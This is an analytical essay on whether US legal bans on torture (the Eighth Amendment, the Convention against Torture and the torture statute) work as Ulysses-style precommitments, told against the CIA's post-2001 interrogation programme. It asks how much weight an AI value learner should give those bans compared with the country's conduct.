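# Legal Bans on Torture as Precommitments, and Their Weight in Learning a Society's Values

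## The question and the events behind it

United States law forbids torture. The Eighth Amendment to the Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishments, the country ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture in 1994, and a federal statute makes torture committed abroad a crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nevertheless ran an interrogation programme using methods that government lawyers had approved in advance. Its officers and contractors waterboarded prisoners, which means pouring water over a bound man's face until he begins to drown. They also kept prisoners awake for days and shackled them in painful positions.

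The evidence about Americans' values on torture is conflicting, and historians and lawyers have argued over it for two decades. The conflict also matters to people who want AI systems to learn human values from evidence, because those systems would have to decide how much weight to give a ban that the United States also broke.

### From the attacks to the Senate report

In October 1999, two years before the attacks, the United States sent a report to the UN committee that monitors the Convention. In it, the government stated plainly that no official may commit, order or tolerate torture and that no emergency can justify it. It also conceded that abuses happen anyway, and it named police violence and prison conditions at home. The law professor John Parry quotes the report at length in *States of Torture*.

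On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum that let the CIA capture and hold people who posed a serious threat. The memorandum did not mention interrogation. The fullest public account of what followed is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), for which staff reviewed more than six million pages of agency records. The CIA took its first prisoner under the memorandum, Abu Zubaydah, into custody in the spring of 2002. That July the agency asked the Justice Department to approve a set of coercive methods. Two contract psychologists, neither of whom had ever worked as an interrogator, had adapted the methods from a military course that prepares American personnel for capture by countries that ignore the Geneva Conventions. On 1 August the department's lawyers approved ten "enhanced interrogation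 techniques". PBS's *What the CIA Did to Its Detainees* lists techniques ranging from grabbing and slapping to cramped confinement, stress positions, sleep deprivation and waterboarding.

In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Feinstein (2014), the committee's chairman, told the Senate the committee had found that interrogators questioned Abu Zubaydah around the clock from 4 to 21 August. During one waterboarding session he stopped responding, and bubbles rose through his open mouth. The CIA later waterboarded Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times.

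The Senate Intelligence Committee counted at least 119 prisoners over the life of the programme, though the CIA had told Congress that it held fewer than 100. The CIA used the enhanced techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 did not meet the 2001 memorandum's standard for detention, including an "intellectually challenged" man whom the CIA held only to put pressure on a relative. Sleep deprivation lasted up to 180 hours, usually with the prisoner standing or in a stress position. In November 2002 a prisoner died, probably of cold, after guards left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor.

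Most Americans learned of none of this at the time. In the spring of 2004, they saw photographs of soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison that the US military ran near Baghdad. Within weeks of their release, the constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson, in *Torture in Iraq* (2004), credited the pictures with starting a public debate that had been "desultory" until then. Abu Ghraib and the CIA programme were separate operations under separate authorities, but many later arguments treat them as one. The CIA's deputy director testified that May that his agency had no authority to do anything like what the photographs showed. Feinstein later called the comparison he had drawn false.

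The programme shrank after that. Bush acknowledged it publicly on 6 September 2006 and moved the 14 prisoners still in CIA custody to Guantánamo Bay. Interrogators last used the enhanced techniques on 8 November 2007. In February 2008 Congress passed a bill limiting the CIA to the methods in the Army Field Manual, the military's public handbook on interrogation, but Bush vetoed it. President Barack Obama imposed the same limit by executive order on 22 January 2009, his third day in office, formally ending the programme.

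The committee approved its study in December 2012 by nine votes to six and published the summary on 9 December 2014. Because a criminal investigation was under way, its staff interviewed no CIA officers and relied on documents and earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general. The CIA contested parts of the study. *Perspectives on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (Miles, 2016), a survey for the Congressional Research Service, compares the two accounts. The agency's director, John Brennan, conceded that it had been unprepared and had managed the early programme badly, but he denied that it had set out to mislead anyone. He said it was "unknowable" whether the techniques themselves had yielded useful information. The dispute is mainly about what the CIA told others and whether the methods worked, and it does not overturn the basic facts of how detainees were treated.

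A president can revoke an executive order, so Feinstein asked Congress to put the limit into a statute. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to do so, and Obama signed the measure that November as part of the annual defence act. It restricts all US agencies to the techniques in the Army Field Manual, or a similar successor, when they question prisoners taken in armed conflict. A few months later Donald Trump, campaigning for the presidency, said that torture works and that he would go "much stronger than waterboarding". *Politics and the Tortured Question of Dignity*, a 2019 law-review comment by Kelly, reports that Trump said as president that he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who advised against torture. Mattis resigned in December 2018, nearly two years into Trump's term.

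The Convention, the torture statute and the 2015 limit have no expiry dates, so they still bind the United States in late 2026 unless Congress has repealed the statutes or the government has formally left the treaty. Kelly's account of the law as of 2019 records neither. A president who wanted to bring the techniques back would need new legislation, or lawyers willing to interpret the existing rules as allowing them, as happened in 2002.

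### What a value learner would have to work with

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and laws, instead of having its designers specify those values. In the usual account, the system starts with many candidate descriptions of what people might want and gives more credence to those that better fit the evidence. It then acts on its best estimate and revises it as more evidence comes in.

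The checking step needs an assumption about how evidence relates to values. The simplest assumption is that people do what they value most, so one can infer their values from their conduct. Economists call a preference inferred from what someone does, rather than what they say, a revealed preference. A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same reveals a preference for tea. The inference is harder for a smoker who buys a packet every morning and tells a friend he couldn't care less about his lungs, but who last New Year gave his sister a large cheque to cash if she ever caught him smoking. The purchases and the cheque are both real evidence about what he values. A system that looks only at the purchases will keep ordering him cigarettes, while one that gives weight to the cheque might refuse.

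The American case has the same structure on a national scale. The law bans torture in every circumstance, but the CIA ran its interrogation programme for more than five years, at a cost of well over 300 million dollars, excluding staff. Public opinion fell between the two. Parry describes officials, journalists and academics openly discussing coercion within weeks of the attacks, although very few mainstream politicians argued for torture as a general policy. Many people in that debate wanted to keep the ban but allow an exception for the "ticking bomb", an imagined case in which a prisoner knows where a device is about to go off. The Convention has no such exception, and the committee found no real instance of the case in the CIA's files.

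The evidence conflicts partly because different people produced it under different conditions. Legislators adopted the bans in public and without an attack fresh in mind. The public formed its views after 2001 in what Feinstein, in her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study, recalls as a climate of pervasive fear, with anthrax arriving in the mail a week after the attacks. A small group working in secret, perhaps 40 or 50 people by her estimate, made the decisions about the CIA's prisoners.

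That last fact makes the programme weaker evidence about the country than it first appears. Revealed preference assumes that the agent made a choice and knew roughly what it was choosing. Voters could not choose a programme they had never heard of. Even the president's role is uncertain. CIA records indicate that nobody at the agency briefed Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006, when 38 of the 39 prisoners had already undergone them. Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had approved the techniques in 2002, but the CIA's former acting general counsel disputed that in a memoir. If the committee is right, the officials who did approve the techniques were also misinformed, so their approval does not show that they would have chosen them knowing the facts. The committee examined 20 prominent successes that the CIA had credited to the techniques and found every claim wrong in some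 fundamental respect.

Still, a learner can't disregard the conduct. Elected leaders created the authority for the programme, Justice Department lawyers cleared it, and the CIA kept using the techniques for another year after Bush disclosed the programme in 2006.

### Three readings of the record

At least three explanations fit most of these facts, and they call for different behaviour from a value learner. Perhaps Americans held the value all along and the country lapsed under pressure. In that case the law is a better guide than the conduct, and the learner should treat the programme as it would treat the smoker's morning packet of cigarettes. Perhaps the value was never deeply held, and the bans were adopted because they were easy to keep until 2001. Then the conduct is better evidence. Or perhaps the country meant the ban when it adopted it and stopped meaning it after the attacks. A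 learner that still followed the old texts would then be acting on a value the country no longer holds.

Feinstein treats the programme as a lapse. In her foreword, she says that it broke American law, treaty obligations and "our values", and that fear explains this without excusing it. The best support for her view is how officials behaved when the declared value came up. An internal CIA email from July 2003 reports White House concern that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack" if anyone briefed him. That summer Bush issued a routine statement for the UN day in support of torture victims, and the White House said that it treated prisoners humanely. The two statements worried the CIA enough that it asked whether it still had political backing. People seldom hide things from colleagues, or worry about a public statement, when they believe that nobody minds. But the White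 House gave the backing, and the programme continued. It had a budget, medical guidelines and a renewed authorisation, which are unusual for a lapse.

Several facts support the view that the value was never deeply held. In 2005 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, wrote that over the decades the agency had kept getting "itself in messes related to interrogation programs". Levinson points out that when the United States ratified the Convention, the Senate attached a narrower, more "interrogator-friendly" definition of torture than the one the UN negotiators had agreed. Courts martial convicted several soldiers over Abu Ghraib, and a court convicted one CIA contractor of assault over a prisoner's death, but Parry notes that the Obama administration charged no official, even though it condemned the programme. Kelly adds that as of 2019 no victim of the CIA's practices had won damages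 in an American court, though some had settled. Officials often spoke of values throughout, but such talk is a poor guide to who was sincere. Bush cited "our values as a Nation" in February 2002 when he directed that prisoners be treated humanely, and Obama's counsel used the same phrase in December 2014 to condemn how they had been treated.

Levinson's essay is also the clearest early argument that the value changed. He argued in June 2004 that September 11 had replaced what people took to be normal with a condition of endless threat, and that older norms, including the ban on torture, were now "up for grabs". The party politics of the next decade partly support him. Parry observes that in 2000 a presidential candidate needed no policy on torture. By 2008 the Republican platform was asking that the next president "preserve all options", and in 2012 the party's nominee, Mitt Romney, promised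 to bring back enhanced techniques. Yet in June 2015, 32 Republican senators joined every Democrat in voting to tighten the law. If the value changed, it probably changed in part of the country and among some politicians more than others. The same caution applies to the other two stories, since a country of 300 million people can contain some who lapsed, some who never cared and some who changed their minds.

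People who favour the lapse explanation often compare the torture bans to the ropes that bind Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. This is a precommitment, an act by which an agent restricts its own later choices because it expects to choose badly then. If the bans are also precommitments, then what Americans did and said under threat resembles Ulysses' begging, and a value learner should side with the earlier decision to adopt the bans. But the comparison is imperfect, because Ulysses' ropes held and his crew could not hear the song, whereas in 2002 the people responsible for upholding the bans were as frightened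 as everyone else.

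## What the Eighth Amendment, the Convention and the torture statute bind

Whether the bans work as precommitments depends on what they bind, and the three main texts differ considerably. The Eighth Amendment is nearly impossible to repeal, but it concerns punishment and barely applies to interrogation. The Convention covers interrogation and allows no exception for emergencies, but American courts cannot apply it directly. The torture statute carries long prison sentences, but it does not apply inside the United States, and Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. A value learner that recorded only that "US law bans torture" would miss these differences.

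### The Eighth Amendment

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail, excessive fines and "cruel and unusual punishments". Its wording comes almost unchanged from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, in which Parliament listed the abuses of the deposed king, James II, and declared them illegal. Virginia had copied the clause into its Declaration of Rights in 1776.

The federal Constitution drafted in 1787 had no such clause, and Patrick Henry objected to the omission at Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788. He warned that Congress might adopt the practice of France, Spain and Germany and torture suspects to make them confess, and he expected it to defend this as necessary to strengthen the government. George Nicholas, who favoured ratification, answered that a declaration of rights was poor security, since Virginia's own had been repeatedly infringed. George Mason, the main author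 of that declaration, replied that it did forbid torture, through its clause on cruel punishments and its rule that nobody need give evidence against himself.

So at least some of the people who wanted a bill of rights were thinking of torture in interrogation, and Henry foresaw the argument that a future government would make for it. This is about as close as the American sources come to Ulysses' reasoning. Others were less sure what they were agreeing to. When the House of Representatives debated the clause in August 1789, Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire complained that it expressed a great deal of humanity but seemed to have no meaning. He said that it was sometimes necessary to hang a man and that villains often deserved a whipping and perhaps the loss of their ears, and he asked whether the clause would prevent such punishments. The House still approved it by a considerable majority.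 Two-thirds of each chamber sent it to the states with the rest of the Bill of Rights, and three-quarters of the states had ratified it by December 1791. These votes are good evidence that the legislators agreed on the words, but rather weaker evidence that they agreed on what the words covered.

The amendment at first restrained only the federal government. The Supreme Court extended it to the states in *Robinson v. California* (1962), and judges apply it by standards of decency that change over time. In *Ingraham v. Wright* (1977), Florida pupils sued over beatings with a wooden paddle, in which one boy was hit more than twenty times. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the clause protects people convicted of crimes and does not cover school discipline. By the same reasoning, it does not protect a suspect or captive under interrogation whom no court has convicted.

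Other parts of the Constitution govern interrogation. Garcia (2009), in *U.N. Convention Against Torture (CAT)*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the due process clauses of the Fifth Amendment, which binds federal officials, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states, forbid official abuse that would "shock the conscience". The phrase comes from *Rochin v. California* (1952), in which police had a suspect's stomach pumped to recover two morphine capsules he had swallowed. This test is more flexible than a flat ban because it names no forbidden acts and leaves room to argue that a grave enough purpose makes harsh treatment less shocking. Garcia adds that foreigners outside the country have few constitutional protections, if any. Nearly everyone the CIA held after 2001 was a foreigner in a foreign prison, so the most firmly entrenched of the three bans hardly applied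 to them.

The Eighth Amendment is very strongly entrenched, meaning that it is protected against repeal by an ordinary majority. Repealing it would take another amendment, approved by two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. Congress and the states have never repealed any part of the Bill of Rights.

### The Convention against Torture

The UN General Assembly issued a declaration against torture in 1975 and two years later asked its Commission on Human Rights to turn it into a treaty. The Assembly adopted the Convention by consensus on 10 December 1984. Stewart (1991), in *The Torture Convention and The Reception of International Criminal Law*, describes it as more a law enforcement treaty than a human rights treaty. He was a State Department lawyer who had worked to win the Senate's consent to it. He observes that most international lawyers already thought torture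 was illegal everywhere. The Convention added a duty for each government to make torture a crime at home and, when a suspected torturer is found on its territory, either to extradite him or to put his case before prosecutors.

The Convention appears to be the first treaty to define torture. Under Article 1, torture is severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally and for a purpose, such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for any reason based on discrimination. An official must inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it, so the definition excludes abuse by private individuals without such involvement. It also excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions, such as a prison sentence.

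The threshold for torture is high. When President Ronald Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate in 1988, the State Department described torture in its analysis as an extreme practice that everyone condemns, and wrote that ordinary police brutality would not usually qualify. Its examples of torture included systematic beating, electric shocks, and tying people up or hanging them in positions that cause extreme pain.

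Article 2(2) provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, the threat of war and political instability, may justify torture. Another paragraph rules out the defence of superior orders. According to the State Department's analysis, the drafters thought the treaty would have little effect without Article 2(2), because governments so often use emergencies to claim extraordinary powers. The drafters were therefore thinking, as Henry had been in 1788, about the times when governments would be tempted to use torture.

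Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture comes under the much weaker Article 16. Governments must work to prevent such treatment in their territory, for instance by training police and reviewing interrogation rules, but they need not make it a crime. The emergency clause, on its wording, covers only torture. The line between torture and lesser ill-treatment therefore matters, because if a lawyer succeeds in reclassifying a technique as lesser ill-treatment, the treaty no longer requires governments to punish it as a crime.

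Enforcement of the Convention relies mostly on reports and criticism. The Committee against Torture, made up of ten elected experts, reviews reports that each government must submit every four years, and it can investigate signs of systematic torture. The United States lets other governments complain about it to the committee if they accept complaints in return. It has not agreed to let individuals bring complaints, and it opted out of the article that would let another country take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

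The Convention is also far easier to leave than the Eighth Amendment is to repeal. Article 31 lets a government withdraw by writing to the UN Secretary-General, effective a year later. The US Constitution does not specify who may take the country out of a treaty, and presidents have done so without asking the Senate. No president had withdrawn from the Convention by early 2026. The official treaty record for the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), which has entries as recent as February 2026, lists the United States among 176 parties.

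### The conditions of 1990

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate consented to the Convention on 27 October 1990, two and a half years after the Reagan administration signed it, but attached reservations, understandings and declarations, which limit or interpret what a state accepts. Stewart explains that in American practice a reservation changes the country's obligation to other states, while an understanding states how the country interprets the treaty and binds only domestically.

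Reagan's original proposal would have narrowed the definition of torture even further, to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics objected, and the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the phrase and sent the Senate a revised list. The Senate therefore consented to the Convention's threshold of "severe" pain, but it qualified the definition in other ways.

The Convention covers only pain inflicted "intentionally", and the American understanding requires that the act be "specifically intended" to inflict it. In criminal law, specific intent means aiming at the result the law forbids, whereas recklessness can be enough for general intent. An interrogator might chain a prisoner to the ceiling to make him talk. He knows the chains will cause severe pain, but he would be just as pleased if the prisoner talked at once. On a strict reading of the American wording, he is not a torturer,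 because he wants information and the pain is incidental. The Justice Department's lawyers took roughly that view in 2002.

Hathaway, Nowlan and Spiegel, in *Tortured Reasoning*, argue that this reading is a mistake. They accept that torture is a crime of specific intent, but they take this to mean acting for a purpose that Article 1 describes. Someone who knowingly inflicts severe pain to get a confession has met the requirement, and courts can infer his state of mind from what he did. In their view, the American understanding clarified the Convention without changing it. Early reactions support them. At the Senate hearing in 1990, critics attacked the American wording on the severity of pain, but nobody objected to the wording on intent. Stewart, writing a year later, also took Article 1 itself to require specific intent. The people who wrote the condition probably did not think they were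 opening a gap, but a motivated reader could use their wording to open one.

The Senate also narrowed mental suffering. The Convention covers any severe mental pain. The American version covers only "prolonged mental harm", and only where the harm results from one of four causes:

- physical pain that is severe, or the threat of it;
- drugs or other procedures that profoundly disrupt the senses or personality, or the threat of them;
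- the threat of imminent death;
- the threat that another person will soon suffer any of these things.

Stewart gives a constitutional reason for the American definition. A criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and some officials thought that "mental suffering" was too vague. The concern was reasonable, but making the definition more precise also excluded some cases. If guards stage a mock execution and the prisoner recovers within days, the suffering may well be severe while it lasts, but it would probably not count as torture under the American definition.

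The United States attached a formal reservation to Article 16, accepting the duty to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only so far as the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments already forbade it. The State Department worried about how broadly "degrading" might be interpreted. It cited a European human rights body's suggestion that Germany might have degraded someone by refusing to recognise a change of sex. Stewart mentions corporal punishment, which the US Constitution allows but the equivalent European treaty does not. Officials first drafted the reservation as an understanding, then relabelled it after conceding that it restricted the obligation.

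On this point, the reservation limited the country's promise to other states to what its own Constitution already required. On one reading, it also brought in the Constitution's geographical limits. If the Constitution barely protects foreigners abroad, then on this reading officials could treat a foreign prisoner overseas cruelly, short of torture, without breaching Article 16. On another reading, the reservation borrowed only the constitutional standard of treatment, not its territorial reach. Congress largely settled the matter in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which bans such cruel treatment of anyone in American custody or control.

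Finally, the Senate declared that the Convention's substantive articles were not self-executing, so judges cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to implement them. The United States still has a duty to other countries to follow those articles, but a prisoner in an American court cannot win by showing that his treatment broke the treaty. American courts have also repeatedly rejected attempts to rely directly on the treaty in deportation cases.

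Another condition shows that senators disagreed about the strength of the promise. Jesse Helms of North Carolina wanted a reservation affirming that nothing in the Convention could require action that the US Constitution prohibited. Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York thought the Senate had made a mistake by attaching the same reservation to the Genocide Convention, because it left other countries unsure what the United States had accepted and might encourage them to invoke their own constitutions too. They compromised on a notice that the president would send to the other parties but leave out of the formal instrument of ratification. The State Department sent it in June 1994, and the United States ratified the Convention against Torture on 21 October.

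### How other governments responded

In February 1996 several European governments responded to the American conditions in statements recorded by the United Nations. Finland objected to the Article 16 reservation, arguing that a reservation that refers generally to national law does not show how far a state has committed itself and may cast doubt on its commitment. The Netherlands considered the same reservation incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. It added that the American understanding of torture appeared to restrict the treaty's definition, but considered this to have no effect on United States obligations. Sweden also objected to the reservation, and Germany stated that the conditions did not affect American obligations.

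None of this had much practical effect. The Netherlands confirmed that the treaty remained in effect between it and the United States, and the American opt-out kept the dispute out of the International Court. But objections sometimes work. Pakistan ratified in 2010 with reservations that subordinated central articles, including the duty to criminalise torture, to its constitution and to Sharia law. At least twenty governments objected in June 2011, and Pakistan withdrew those reservations that September. Fiji dropped its reservation on the definition of torture in 2020. The American conditions are narrower than Pakistan's were, because the reservation affects Article 16 and leaves the ban on torture itself in place. The United States has kept them for more than thirty years, though, which a learner should take as some evidence that the country wanted a smaller commitment than the Convention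 offered.

### The torture statute

The Convention required the United States to make torture a crime wherever its nationals commit it. The Senate had insisted that implementing legislation come before ratification, and Congress passed the torture statute in spring 1994. The statute needed only ordinary majorities and the president's signature, and a later Congress could repeal it the same way.

To convict someone under the torture statute, prosecutors must prove that he acted under colour of law, meaning with real or apparent official authority. They must also prove that he specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering, that the victim was in his custody or physical control, and that the act took place outside the United States. The statute copies the Senate's definition of mental harm almost word for word. It is broader than the Convention in that prosecutors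 need not prove a purpose such as extracting a confession. It covers American nationals, and foreigners who are present in the United States.

The torture statute sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. It also punishes attempts, and conspirators face the same penalties except death. Congress added the conspiracy offence in October 2001 as part of the Patriot Act, strengthening the ban on torture only weeks after the September 11 attacks.

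Congress created no matching crime for torture at home because it assumed that existing laws against assault, maiming and murder covered it. Until 2004 the torture statute, which applies only outside the United States, counted American military bases and other government premises abroad as part of the country when an American was the offender or the victim. An American who tortured a prisoner in such a place therefore seems to have fallen outside the statute, although he could still be charged with assault or murder. Congress closed this gap in October 2004, some months after the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared.

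Only federal prosecutors can enforce the statute, and victims cannot sue under it. A 1992 law, which Congress passed over the executive branch's objections, lets victims sue for torture, but only when the torturer acted under the authority of a foreign nation. Prosecutors have seldom used the criminal statute. Garcia found one conviction in its first fourteen years, that of Charles "Chuckie" Taylor Jr., whose father had been president of Liberia, and prosecutors have won only a few more since. Enforcement also depends on the Justice Department, whose lawyers approved the CIA's techniques in 2002. The department is a weak safeguard because it both enforces the statute and judges whether the government is complying with it.

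### The three texts compared

| | Eighth Amendment | Convention | Torture statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, 1789–1791 | UN consensus in 1984; two-thirds of senators present in 1990; US ratification in 1994 | Ordinary act of Congress, 1994 |
| Who must obey | Federal government, and the states since 1962 | The United States as a country | Officials and others acting under colour of law |
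| What it forbids | Cruel and unusual punishment after conviction | Torture everywhere; lesser ill-treatment only as far as the Constitution does | Torture outside the United States |
| Exception for emergencies | None in the text | Article 2(2) expressly rules it out for torture | None in the text |
| Enforcement | Courts | Committee against Torture, through reports and criticism | Federal prosecutors |
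| How to undo it | Constitutional amendment | One year's written notice | Ordinary act of Congress |

The Eighth Amendment, the Convention and the torture statute are hard to treat as a single strong commitment. The Eighth Amendment is the hardest to undo but covers interrogation least, and the Convention, which addresses emergencies most directly, has the weakest means of enforcement in American courts. But none of the three makes an exception for emergencies.

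Before September 2001 the US government did not claim an emergency exception either. In its 1999 report to the Committee against Torture, it ruled out emergencies as an excuse for lesser cruel treatment as well as for torture, which is more than Article 2(2) requires. The executive branch wrote this about its own powers in calm conditions, which strongly suggests that it was a considered view. But such reports are not legally binding, and the government does not seem to have given them much priority. Garcia notes that the report was due in November 1995 and reached the committee almost four years late. The next one was due on 19 November 2001, and the government submitted it in May 2005.

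## The Ulysses model of a constitution and the objections to it

A law that binds only other people is not a precommitment, however severe, permanent or sincerely meant it is. Writers have nevertheless long claimed that constitutions are precommitments. Spinoza thought that even kings copy Ulysses when they instruct their judges to uphold the law against everyone, including a king who orders something illegal. US Senator John Potter Stockton said in 1871 that constitutions are chains men put on while sane so that they will not kill themselves in a frenzy. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a constitution as Peter sober binding Peter drunk. *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation (Rothwell, 2025), quotes Stockton and Hayek to show how popular the idea has been, then argues that both its supporters and its critics misunderstand what a commitment is.

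### How the model works

The Hungarian philosopher János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, breaks the model into steps. At time 1 an agent, A, is calm and lucid. He foresees that at time 2 temptation or fear will cloud his judgement and defeat his will. He therefore authorises someone else, B, to stop him from acting on what he will want then, and tells B exactly what to do.

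The model assumes a cognitive asymmetry, meaning that A judges better when he binds himself than when he is bound. This explains why A needs ropes and why his first decision should win, because he regards it as his own and disowns the second in advance. A's instructions must be exact because letting B decide when to untie him would put him in B's power. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied until the ship had passed the island, whatever he said, so the crew had nothing to decide. In Kis's terms, the ropes increase Ulysses' capacity for autonomy, because his lasting plan survives a short madness, and the instructions keep him in charge of what happens while he is tied.

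A law that works like Ulysses' ropes therefore has to meet five conditions:

- the agent that adopts it is the same agent that it later restrains;
- that agent foresees the temptation;
- it is lucid when it adopts the law;
- its instructions leave the restrainer nothing to decide;
- the restrainer is independent, and does not feel the temptation too.

The last condition is easy to overlook because Homer takes care of it with the wax.

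### From one man to a country

The modern debate starts with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, which is mostly about individuals. Elster wanted to show that people who know they are weak-willed can still act rationally by arranging things in advance. He offered constitutions as a tentative example, suggesting that periodic elections might be "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". Voters who could dismiss a government on any day might do so in anger, and a fixed term makes them wait.

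About ten years later the political theorist Stephen Holmes used the idea to defend constitutions against the charge that they let the dead rule the living. He argued that a democratic people imposes constitutional limits on itself. As Kis summarises him, his main point is that a crowd cannot decide anything as a body until it has settled how to decide, and it will never settle anything else if every losing side can reopen the voting rules. Framers who make those rules hard to change therefore help later generations, and Holmes thought this would hold even if everyone were always rational.

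The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that this is not precommitment. A community that agrees to decide by majority vote has not excluded any particular decision, whereas Ulysses tied himself up to prevent one particular act. The torture bans resemble Ulysses' case, since they forbid a specific act and have nothing to do with how the country makes decisions. Holmes's argument may well justify fixed election dates, but it doesn't support a ban on torture. A defender of the bans needs to appeal to the cognitive asymmetry or a substitute for it.

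### A later majority is not a madness

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, and in a book the following year, attacked the asymmetry itself. Ulysses is one man who begs for release only because of the song, whereas the citizens of a democracy disagree constantly and mostly in good faith. If one majority adopts a principle and a later one wants to drop it, the distribution of opinion has changed, but this does not show that the first majority spoke for the real community and the second was out of its mind. Waldron also thought it presumptuous of constitution-makers to assume that later majorities will use their power to crush minorities. He has himself defended the ban on torture, so his objection is to using precommitment as a justification.

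The American argument over torture partly supports his view. Levinson (2003) applied this vocabulary to the torture ban in a law review article, *"Precommitment" and "Postcommitment"*. In an essay published the same year in Dissent's *The Debate on Torture*, he asked whether there should be any legal limits on the fight against "virtual states", armed groups that have no territory and that ordinary deterrence does not work against. He began with the case for an absolute ban. Article 2(2) of the Convention means, in American constitutional language, that not even the most compelling state interest can justify torture. But he also pointed out that several parties to the treaty stood accused of torturing people anyway.

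The debate over legalising some torture, which scholars carried on in journals over several years, does not look much like Ulysses screaming at the mast. Allen (2005), in *Warrant to Torture?*, describes the view Levinson defended in Dissent as very close to that of Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor and civil rights lawyer who proposed legalising some torture under warrant. Allen rejects the proposal, but he calls both men's arguments nuanced and accepts that they wanted to reduce the amount of torture that actually happens. Levinson thinks the debate needs both the writer Ariel Dorfman, who rejects torture of anyone, anywhere, and the judge Richard Posner, who thought that a grave enough threat can justify torture and that anyone unsure of this is unfit for a responsible post.

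Other evidence looks more like judgement distorted by fear, which the Ulysses model is meant to guard against. *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* describes a newspaper feature, published less than a week after the attacks, about a quiz in a university ethics class. The students could choose from four responses, including trials in the United States and an international tribunal. Most chose to execute the perpetrators on sight and to torture those involved. Whether fear generally distorts judgement in this way is an empirical question, but a value learner would be making a mistake if it gave the quiz the same weight as Levinson's essay or dismissed both as panic.

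It would also have to separate distortion from new information. Ulysses learns nothing relevant from the Sirens' song, since swimming ashore is as fatal as it was before. Americans did learn something from the September 11 attacks about what a small group could do to them, and a person who changes his mind because he has learned something is not in Ulysses' position. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the earlier decision-makers would have chosen differently had they known what people learned later. There is some evidence that the Convention's drafters would not have. They did not foresee hijacked airliners, but they had emergencies in mind when they ruled out exceptions.

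A narrower defence of the metaphor accepts that disagreement is permanent. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, finds "considerable truth" in the comparison with Ulysses even though people disagree deeply about what particular rights require. In his view, people can want limits on their own power without thinking of themselves as predators. They may recognise that evidence conflicts, concepts are vague and everyone's experience is partial, and welcome review of their decisions by someone less affected by these problems. This defence fits much of the torture debate, in which most officials said they opposed torture and argued about what counted as torture. It fits open proposals for torture warrants less well, because there the disagreement is about the ban itself.

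### Interpretation and delay

Waldron's second objection is that judges have more discretion than Ulysses' crew. The sailors do little more than follow his orders, whereas judges have to work out what an abstract principle means for a case that its authors never considered. When the Supreme Court divided five to four over whether the Eighth Amendment covers the beating of schoolchildren, neither side could claim to be merely following an earlier instruction. The nine judges made a new decision, and a critic of judicial power can reasonably ask why it should count as the people's own.

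Waluchow answers by giving up exact instructions. He compares a charter of rights to a living tree whose meaning grows through decided cases, as the common law does. He accepts that people who hold this view will tend to reject interpretive methods that treat rights as fixed precommitments. This is a sensible account of how courts behave, but it makes it harder to say that a later court is enforcing what the adopters decided. A value learner would have to treat the judges' contribution as separate evidence from the text.

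Waldron also argued that a delay is enough to guard against short outbreaks of hysteria. If the danger is that a legislature will pass a terrible law in the week after an attack, a compulsory waiting period can prevent this without putting the question beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. The Convention already imposes such a delay, since withdrawal takes effect a year after notice.

This remedy would have done nothing in 2002, because no legislature had to act. The government neither left the Convention nor asked Congress to repeal the torture statute. The episode was also long. Almost eleven months passed between the attacks and the approval of the CIA's techniques, and interrogators were still using them in November 2007. But this length is a problem for defenders of the Ulysses model too, because a supposed fit of madness that lasts for six years and continues through a presidential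 election starts to look like a change of mind.

Waluchow describes a Canadian rule that lets a legislature pass a law infringing certain constitutional rights if it acknowledges the infringement and renews the law every five years. Most people who support the ban would find a similar rule for torture morally repellent. But it would have made the evidence clearer by forcing Congress to vote openly for or against torture, and no such vote took place.

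### Reliable procedures in place of a sober mind

Kis accepts that a people disagrees in good faith and that judges use their own judgement, but he denies that either fact defeats precommitment. He treats the story of Ulysses as one version of a more general structure, in which one way of deciding is more likely than another to reach correct decisions. He calls this epistemic asymmetry. With Ulysses, the asymmetry comes from his state of mind, but it can also come from the decision-makers' knowledge and incentives, and from whether anyone can challenge them. A sane community can therefore have reason to bind itself to the better procedure and rule out decisions that only the worse one would allow.

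An obvious difficulty is that people who disagree about decisions will probably also disagree about which procedure gets them right. Waldron had already said that one cannot test a procedure by its results or by procedural principles, because people dispute both. Kis replies that some evidence about a procedure does not depend on anyone's view of its results. For example, a patient who knows no medicine can still notice that one doctor examined him and the other did not.

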